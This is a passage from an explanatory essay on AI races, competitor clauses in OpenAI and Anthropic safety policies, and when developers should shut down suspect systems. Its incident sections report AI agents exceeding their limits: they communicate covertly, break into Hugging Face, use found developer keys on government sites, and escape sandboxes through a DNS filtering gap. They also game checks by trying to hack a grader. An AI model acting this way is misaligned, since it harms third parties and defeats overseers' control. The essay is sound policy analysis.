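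If the worried side believed *d* was 0.7, it would stop and leave the optimist to continue alone. The worried side's caution does not restrain the optimist in either case.

A mistake about the other side's beliefs can do the same damage as a real disagreement. Suppose one side believes *d* is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.5. Each could accept stopping if the other stopped too. But if the second side wrongly thinks its rival puts *d* at 0.2, it will expect the rival to continue, and will continue itself. The first side will see this and continue too.

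The sides may also think that one system is more dangerous than the other. In this game, with *k* = 0, a side's best choice depends only on the risk from its own system. The rival's system may also destroy everything, but that risk lowers the value of both options by the same proportion. Suppose each side puts the risk at 20% for its own system and 50% for the rival's. Both continue, and both put the chance of catastrophe at 60%. A low opinion of the rival's safety work therefore gives a side no reason to continue in this game, though it does make a joint shutdown more valuable to that side.

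### Races in which teams skimp on safety

Researchers have published more elaborate models of such races. Most concern the development of a new technology, where the players choose how much care to take. Few deal directly with switching off an existing system, so they apply to deferral by analogy.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus the *enmity* between teams. When enmity is 1, a team considers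 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability shows how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. At a maximum of 2, differences in skill can be twice as large as the most a team could gain by abandoning all precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Situation | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
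|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always raises the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, because each then sees little to gain from skipping any one precaution. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the next team allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and so accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

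There are exceptions. Public information is safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the table's last row. Extra competitors can also make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. At full enmity and a maximum capability of 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

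A later model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), qualifies the result about information. In this model, revealing capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less but gives states that are close more reason to cut corners. An accurate estimate of the lead over China could therefore calm a race if the lead is large, or make it worse if the lead is small.

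In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot choose to stop. One of them always builds the AI, and they decide only how carefully to work. The model is therefore a poor guide to shutdown decisions, but a reasonable guide to the pressure on a developer that has decided to continue and must choose how much monitoring to pay for.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The stronger version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. This problem is known as the *safety-performance tradeoff*. Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is worse for each state than losing the race.

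They find that a neck-and-neck race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. Between bitter enemies, a state that is behind but still capable will cut corners because it can't win otherwise, so the danger falls when it catches up. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance even if it gambles, that state holds back, and the danger rises when it catches up. A developer that shuts down its best system and drops behind a hated rival may therefore be tempted to rush out a replacement. If the developer defers the shutdown and stays ahead, the rival may be tempted to rush instead.

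They also find that repairs that make a technology safer can raise the total risk, because people are readier to use it. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version when each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds off, and above 20% the leader does too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore start the race that the higher risk had prevented. Larger improvements do eventually make everyone safer.

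The same thing can happen in the two-player game above. At *d* = 0.4 both sides can agree to stop, which removes the danger from both systems. If extra safety training lowers *d* to 0.3, continuing becomes the dominant strategy, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 51%. A partial fix to a suspect system can therefore be worse than none if it leads both committees to keep going.

Stafford and colleagues look only at the safest equilibrium when there are several, so real states might do worse. They also assume that a state can't cause a disaster once it has fully mastered the technology. A developer can't count on this if the system it is trying to master may be hiding its aims.

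### Races between countries and between companies

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models the contest between the United States and China. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates and spends less effort on reducing risks. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophic risk. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, less than half, of succeeding first.

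If the other country keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 1.6 and in a coordination game if it is above 1.6.

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* is, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country is enough to impose the whole cost on both. Once one country has accelerated, the other can't reduce that cost by holding back. They list this assumption among the model's limitations, and it matters a great deal for a shutdown, because a country can reduce the danger by stopping alone if two running systems are more dangerous than one.

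The same analysis also covers countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. The countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime, which gives them something to lose by breaking a truce. If *c* is 1 in the example above, a country still gains 0.6 by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as it yields about 0.07 more per round in ordinary benefits than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be 0.6, nine times as much. A truce between rivals therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, which is also when a suspect system would be most dangerous.

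*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a harsher game. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds breakthrough "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

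The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repeated interaction, which can sustain restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but worsens the rivalry in Root's. Repetition helps when each side expects to lose future benefits by cheating, but it helps less if one early success could end the contest. Root's conclusion, like the others, follows from assumed payoffs. His model shows that rational, self-interested rivals could sabotage each other, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is.

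Rival companies can outnumber rival states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Competition makes firms less careful in this model, although one might expect the opposite because a reputation for safety can attract customers. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the chance that it ends in disaster goes up.

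If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when reaching AGI has become a bad bet on average. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that left the race would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The worried side in the game above reasons the same way when it continues at *d* = 0.5.

Several things make a race safer in the model, including merging firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it may also reduce the danger, because they can do more safety work. A cautious public project can slow the private firms. If one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

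That last result is encouraging for a developer considering a shutdown, but it doesn't hold in every race. In the two-player game, if one side visibly and irrevocably stops, the rival will stop too if *d* is 0.5. If *d* is 0.2, the rival will continue and take 0.8 of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that spending on safety reduces the danger, which may be less true for a misaligned system that has learned to pass its tests.

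### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether the AI race is called a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game matters because the two names suggest different policies. An agreement to stop needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would break it if it could, while in a coordination game each side will keep the agreement as long as it believes the other is doing so. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma often mean that a developer has no real choice.

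In a well-known 2024 case for this view, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a government which takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for ever. He thought any arms-control agreement would be unstable because either side could quickly break out of it. Hunter Ash added in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. But safety advocates themselves hold that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that has refrained from building one has nothing to retaliate with.

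*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this position mathematically. Even players that fully account for the cost of their own ruin deploy too early, because each ignores the equal cost to the other. The paper concludes that when the winner takes nearly all of the prize, racing is the only rational strategy "even in the face of existential risk".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both Aschenbrenner and Ash and replies to them. In the post's model, whoever wins the race loses control of its AI with some probability, and then everyone is doomed. If neither side builds, nothing happens. A side that could build alone should do so only if

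chance of doom < value of winning / (value of winning + badness of doom).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the limit is 50%, which is roughly the figure Ash had in mind. If doom is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%. The game is a stag hunt when the chance of doom is above the limit. Several heads of AI companies have publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement not to build could be stable.

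This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Fear of losing gives a side a reason to race against a rival that is racing, but not against one that has stopped. Likewise, in the two-player game, the 0.2 a side gets for stopping alone does not affect the 0.375 limit. If that side got nothing, the upper limit would rise from 0.6 to 1 and neither side would ever stop alone, but both could still stop together.

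A weaker form of Ash's argument still holds after this reply. A country can't be sure that its rival has stopped, and the worse losing would be, the surer it has to be before it stops too. At *d* = 0.4, a side that expected to get nothing if it stopped alone should continue if it saw more than a 10% chance that its rival would continue, compared with 25% in the original game. The problem is then trust and inspection, which a treaty might address.

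In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. One country is ahead, and they vary how decisive victory is and how much luck is involved, which gives four "worlds". Both countries pause in one world and race in another. In a third, either of these outcomes is stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up.

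In their model, whether countries race or pause depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If two countries are equally capable, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in their notation), both race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face the problem of trust, and above 8.9 both pause. If the winner's advantage is smaller (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1), these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

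Two of the paper's seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, so they have an interest in showing that a ban could work. Even so, the paper is fairly restrained. It says that competition still dominates, and claims only that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. The two countries in its model choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Real governments might disagree about its severity as much as about its probability.

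If AGI matters less to China than to Silicon Valley, as CNAS found, there may be no race to build it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear public sign that China is racing. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race comes almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in a desperate race. But China may feel forced to race if enough Americans insist that it already is. A government could also race in secret, so a lack of public signs proves little.

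Much of this dispute is about how likely catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with defeat. The two camps often use much the same game but different estimates. Given its own estimates, a government that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, or no worse than defeat, faces a prisoner's dilemma even if it is wrong about the danger, while one that takes extinction seriously probably does not.

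The case for treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma is weaker for a suspect system than for AI development in general, because there is specific evidence against the system and *d* should be higher. This holds only if the rival has similar evidence about its own system and believes it. If the rival sees no problem, it is like the optimist in the earlier example, and the developer can't expect its own good reasons for stopping to persuade the rival.

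### Threats of sabotage

A rival can also try to deter a state from continuing by threatening sabotage. In their 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state won't bid for dominance through AI if it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

In the two-player game, such a threat lowers the payoff of continuing alone. Take *d* = 0.2, where a side that continues alone expects 0.64 and a side that stops with its rival gets 0.5. Suppose first that a successful attack halts the system before it does any harm and puts the two sides back on equal terms, with 0.5 each. The threat then deters nobody, because a side that continues alone gets 0.5 if the attack succeeds, the same as if it had stopped with its rival, and still expects 0.64 if the attack fails.

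For the threat to work, an attack must leave its target worse off than stopping would. Suppose the attack also destroys equipment, so that the target ends up with 0.3. Continuing alone is now better than stopping only if 0.64(1 − *m*) + 0.3*m* is more than 0.5, where *m* is the chance that the attack succeeds. If *m* is above 41%, a side does better to stop when its rival has stopped. Both sides stopping then becomes an equilibrium, and the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game. Both sides continuing is still an equilibrium, unless they would also attack each other in that case.

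A threat deters only if the target believes that the rival would carry it out. If the whole prize is worth 1, a side that has stopped while the other continues can expect 0.16 if it does nothing. Suppose that an attack has a half chance of success, which would give the attacker 0.5, and that failure would leave it with 0.16. Attacking is then worth 0.33 on average if it doesn't start a war. If war would leave both sides with nothing, the attack is worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below about 52%. If war would instead be worth −1 to the attacker, the limit is 13%. It would be lower still between nuclear powers.

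*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, calls MAIM a useful idea but argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could strike hard enough without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But Rendall and colleagues add that a government might take the risk if it saw that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

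Deterrence would therefore be weakest early on, when a developer is running a suspect system internally and outsiders can see little. It would be strongest once the system is visibly speeding up research, but by then an attack might come too late. The threat of attack also gives developers a reason to hide their systems from rivals, which will make it harder for them to prove later that they have switched those systems off.

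MAIM also works only if a side that stops is left alone. In Root's single-round game, each country sabotages the other as a matter of course, so restraint does not protect either one. A developer that expects attacks either way has no extra reason to shut its system down, and may want it even more, to defend its network.

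## What AI companies' rules and decisions show

Game theory explains why two careful committees might both keep dangerous systems running, but it doesn't show how real companies behave. Some AI companies' published safety rules cover what happens when a competitor is less careful. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide several times whether to stop or delay something while their rivals carried on.

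A *competitor clause* is a provision in a company's safety rules that lets the company relax a requirement because of what other developers do. OpenAI's rules contain an explicit one. Anthropic's rules have a similar effect because some of its promises depend on what its competitors do.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

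OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that ability, but it must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

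An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The person responsible for the company's commercial position therefore also decides whether competition justifies weaker safeguards.

Under the framework, OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions apply to this judgement, so a careless rival could influence a decision without OpenAI formally relaxing any requirements.

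The first condition may be hard to meet. Outsiders can test a public model, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but they can't easily learn what safeguards a rival uses on a system that only the rival's staff can reach. The framework also starts from what a model can do, not from signs that it is misaligned. OpenAI has to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working, but the framework doesn't specify when the company must switch off a model already in use.

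Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI has since begun to revise the whole framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the rewrite followed signs that a coming model, Astra, was near the Critical level for hacking. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level.

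### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's earlier rules committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that those rules included a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

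Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) gives the reasoning in more detail. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

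The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that same strong argument.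 Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

Both promises are narrow. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be able to show that nobody else is close. The second promise lapses if a single competitor is careless. Neither promise requires a delay in a close race with one reckless company, although a suspect system could be especially dangerous in that situation.

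Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and the July version says that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even when neither promise applied. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company was replacing hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments", though he preferred an open change to a promise quietly broken later.

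The new policy is stricter about procedure. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk industry-wide, but justify continuing partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway. If so, its published risk report must compare its models and precautions with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. The report must also set out any benefits of "continuing to maintain our existing models", which comes close to requiring a written case for deferral.

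The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board, must also approve. Anthropic may redact the public version but must disclose that it has. OpenAI's clause does not require the board's approval in advance.

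### How small increases add up

The argument for such clauses is that one company halting alone may do little good. If another company's model will already help terrorists make a weapon, its refusal prevents less harm, because the terrorists can use the other model. It may also lose customers to its less careful rival. A rule that ignored this could seriously harm a company while barely reducing the risk.

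This argument works best for misuse, which is the main subject of OpenAI's rules on weapons. An attacker needs only one helpful model, so each additional one adds less danger. But each misaligned system may cause a catastrophe by itself, so a company that keeps a suspect system running because its rival has one too is adding a second source of danger.

Suppose that one careless developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, while five other companies run systems with a 1% chance each. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

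1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁵ = 9.7%.

Now suppose that the five companies relax their safeguards one after another, until each of their systems carries a 4% risk. Every one of them is still safer than the careless developer, and no single change adds more than 2.7 percentage points. But the total has risen to

1 − 0.95 × 0.96⁵ = 22.5%.

The later changes also look smaller than the earlier ones, and the last company to relax adds only 2.4 points. A company can more easily call its own contribution small as the others become more dangerous. If a new competitor then releases a system with an 8% risk, the other companies can relax again and still be safer than the worst company.

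OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this, depending on the baseline. If each company compares the total risk with what it was just before its own decision, every step may pass. If they all compare it with the original 9.7%, the later steps should fail. The framework doesn't specify a baseline or define a "meaningful" increase. Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total.

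This objection doesn't rule out every competitor clause. If a company's halt sent its customers to the careless developer, total risk could still rise. A company that makes this claim should estimate how much use would shift and how much more dangerous the other system is, as in the earlier comparison of system risk with rival risk. The existence of a worse competitor doesn't establish either figure.

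### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

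OpenAI had clearer evidence than the fictional OpenBrain committee, which had only ambiguous probe readings, because OpenAI's agents had actually attacked another company. But those agents were taking part in a test, and ending a test is much easier for a company than switching off a system its staff use every day.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

After the attack, both companies held back some of their work. The table lists the main decisions of that year.

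| Decision | What kind of measure it was | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes an internal model offline (July) | A temporary withdrawal, the nearest case to a shutdown | Severe problems with a misaligned model |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra (7 August) | Slower development, with some internal activities suspended | Tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training (announced 18 August) | A training pause | The Hugging Face attack and the tests of Astra |
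| OpenAI pauses its most advanced models (20 September to 1 October) | A pause in training, evaluation and internal use with tools | An agent's escape from a restricted training environment |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | A withheld release | Alignment concerns, including unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run by at least six weeks (November) | A postponed start | No particular incident |

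Little is public about the July withdrawal. Commenting on OpenAI's own account, thezvi wrote that the problems were severe enough to force the company to take the model offline while it built new safeguards. He praised OpenAI for doing so and for its candour.

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra shows how much discretion a safety rule can leave a company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. The framework calls for a halt when a model has Critical ability, but OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule this out, so it slowed the release. A more cautious company might have halted until it knew whether Astra had that ability. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that OpenAI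 had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so high that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the August pause in training to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI had already explained that Astra took no part in the attack, so these were separate problems. Both problems, along with OpenAI's rapid research progress, made better monitoring and containment more urgent.

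The September escape was less serious. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent assigned to retrieve information tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to get around the network restrictions and contact a public chatbot. Within fifteen minutes, OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI blocked the gap in two separate layers and abandoned the training run, planning to start a new one with more alignment measures.

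OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found developer keys and used them to collect public data from the Department of Education. OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

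Three days later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent repair software, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a security control. The company could withhold this version without taking an earlier one away from anyone.

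北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which Claude models had escaped their test environments. The network isolation was set up wrongly, and models reached real servers. One uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some training environments and paused non-essential training. The delay to pretraining in November was a separate decision.

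### Rivals and the cost of pausing

OpenAI's stated reasons for its pauses concerned its own models, not its competitors. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised with staff the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs, but had said that agreement might be difficult. Nine days later OpenAI began an eleven-day pause alone, despite the lack of an agreement.

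Neither company has said how much of its lead it lost through these decisions. OpenAI said its pause set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Constantin put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If every American developer needed that much extra computing power for the same work, a tenfold advantage over China would shrink to about 8.3 times, which is still large.

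The American government did use its rival as an argument against slowing down. Condon reported that after the September incidents, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and would stay there. He had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI. A large lead is a weak reason to refuse a short pause, since a country with a larger lead risks less by pausing.

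### Slowing down without stopping

In his two essays of 2026, Amodei takes the threat from authoritarian states seriously but still calls for slower AI development. In September he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models provide far better evidence, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment research.

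In November, Amodei again rejected a general stop. But he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or obliged to hold it back "when something looks wrong". A person can therefore accept his argument about authoritarian states and still favour shutting down a particular suspect system.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would set limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, while under shared rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. Such rules might be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to hold back if the others do, but they would need enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does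 better by going ahead whatever the others do.

The proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and what a company would have to do to pass. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model has reached a limit. But the proposal concerns moves to more capable systems, so a company could obey every limit and still be running a suspect system built before the rules began.

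The AI Futures Project thinks such measures don't go nearly far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China isn't that long, so the two countries would probably have to coordinate. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown.

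If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. So he agrees with Amodei that a rival can limit how long a country should hold back, but they disagree about how much time alignment research needs and when to give up on an agreement. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than the American lead, which is usually six to twelve months at most, so gaining that time would require slowing Chinese development or reaching an agreement.

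### How much time a delay buys

Lifland's group also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods during the delay, which the company can use once the training run starts.

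Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept doing this throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the forecasting model's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

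Amodei's recommended waiting period of 60 to 90 days would lead to corresponding delays of about two months and three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. All are medians of wide distributions, from a group that forecasts very rapid progress and advocates a pause. They are better suited to comparing measures than to predicting dates.

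Keeping a better model out of research for two weeks can delay progress more than postponing training for six weeks. Shutting down a suspect system that a company uses for research would also take a better model out of that work. To estimate how much a shutdown would delay progress, people should therefore ask how much the system speeds up research, not how long the company has spent training it.

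A developer with a lead of several months could shut down a suspect system for two weeks and stay ahead, but it doesn't know beforehand whether two weeks will be enough. If the investigation confirms its suspicions, it may have to use a weaker model until it has built a replacement, as OpenBrain does in the second ending of "AI 2027".

### Systems that people already rely on

Most of the decisions of 2026 affected models that few people depended on yet. OpenAI could abandon a training run because nobody was using the unfinished model, and Anthropic postponed a model that didn't yet exist. The September pause stopped OpenAI's internal use of the most advanced models with tools, but 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and the public service for software developers kept running, so it was at most a partial and temporary shutdown.

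The best precedent is OpenAI's decision in July to take an internal model offline. It shows that a leading developer will temporarily withdraw a misaligned model in the middle of a race. The case would be more informative if OpenAI's staff had come to need the model for research or network defence, because they would have had a stronger reason to resist its withdrawal. It also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the evidence had been weaker or the repairs had taken a year.

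These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes any stop impossible. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work without a promise from Anthropic, Google or any Chinese company to do the same. But a few weeks is a small part of the lead that American developers have over China by most estimates, so the 2026 cases provide little evidence about a shutdown that would use up the whole lead.

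Stopping a system can also be a technical problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a replacement, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

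## When the external threat is used as an excuse

A company that says competition forces it to keep a suspect system running may believe this or may have other reasons, such as revenue, convenience or reluctance to admit a mistake. Citing a foreign threat is easier to defend in public than any of these.

### What counts as a pretext

An external threat is a *pretext* for deferral if the people in charge cite it but would have deferred the shutdown anyway. This can be true even when the threat is real.

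| | The decision depends on the threat | The decision would be the same without it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is about as serious as people claim | Justified alarm | Pretext, citing a real threat |
| The threat is much less serious | Honest error | Pretext, citing an exaggerated threat |

From outside, an honest error can look just like a pretext. When better information arrives, people who made an honest error change their decision, while people who were using a pretext keep it and find another reason.

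People can use a threat as an excuse while sincerely believing in it. An executive whose company depends on a suspect system may really fear a rival and never notice that she would have kept the system even if there were no rival.

Committees are harder to judge because their members vote for different reasons. In "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 running. Suppose two of the six would have voted to stop if there had been no Chinese rival. Without the rival, the vote would have been 6–4 for stopping. The committee's decision therefore depended on the threat, even though the other four would have voted to continue regardless.

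A decision can also have two reasons, each sufficient on its own. A government might keep a system both because it saves money and because it blocks cyberattacks. If the savings alone would have been enough for the government to keep it, the threat of cyberattacks counts as a pretext, but it may still justify the decision. Exposing a pretext shows that people gave a misleading account of their reasons, without showing that they decided wrongly.

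### How the excuse works

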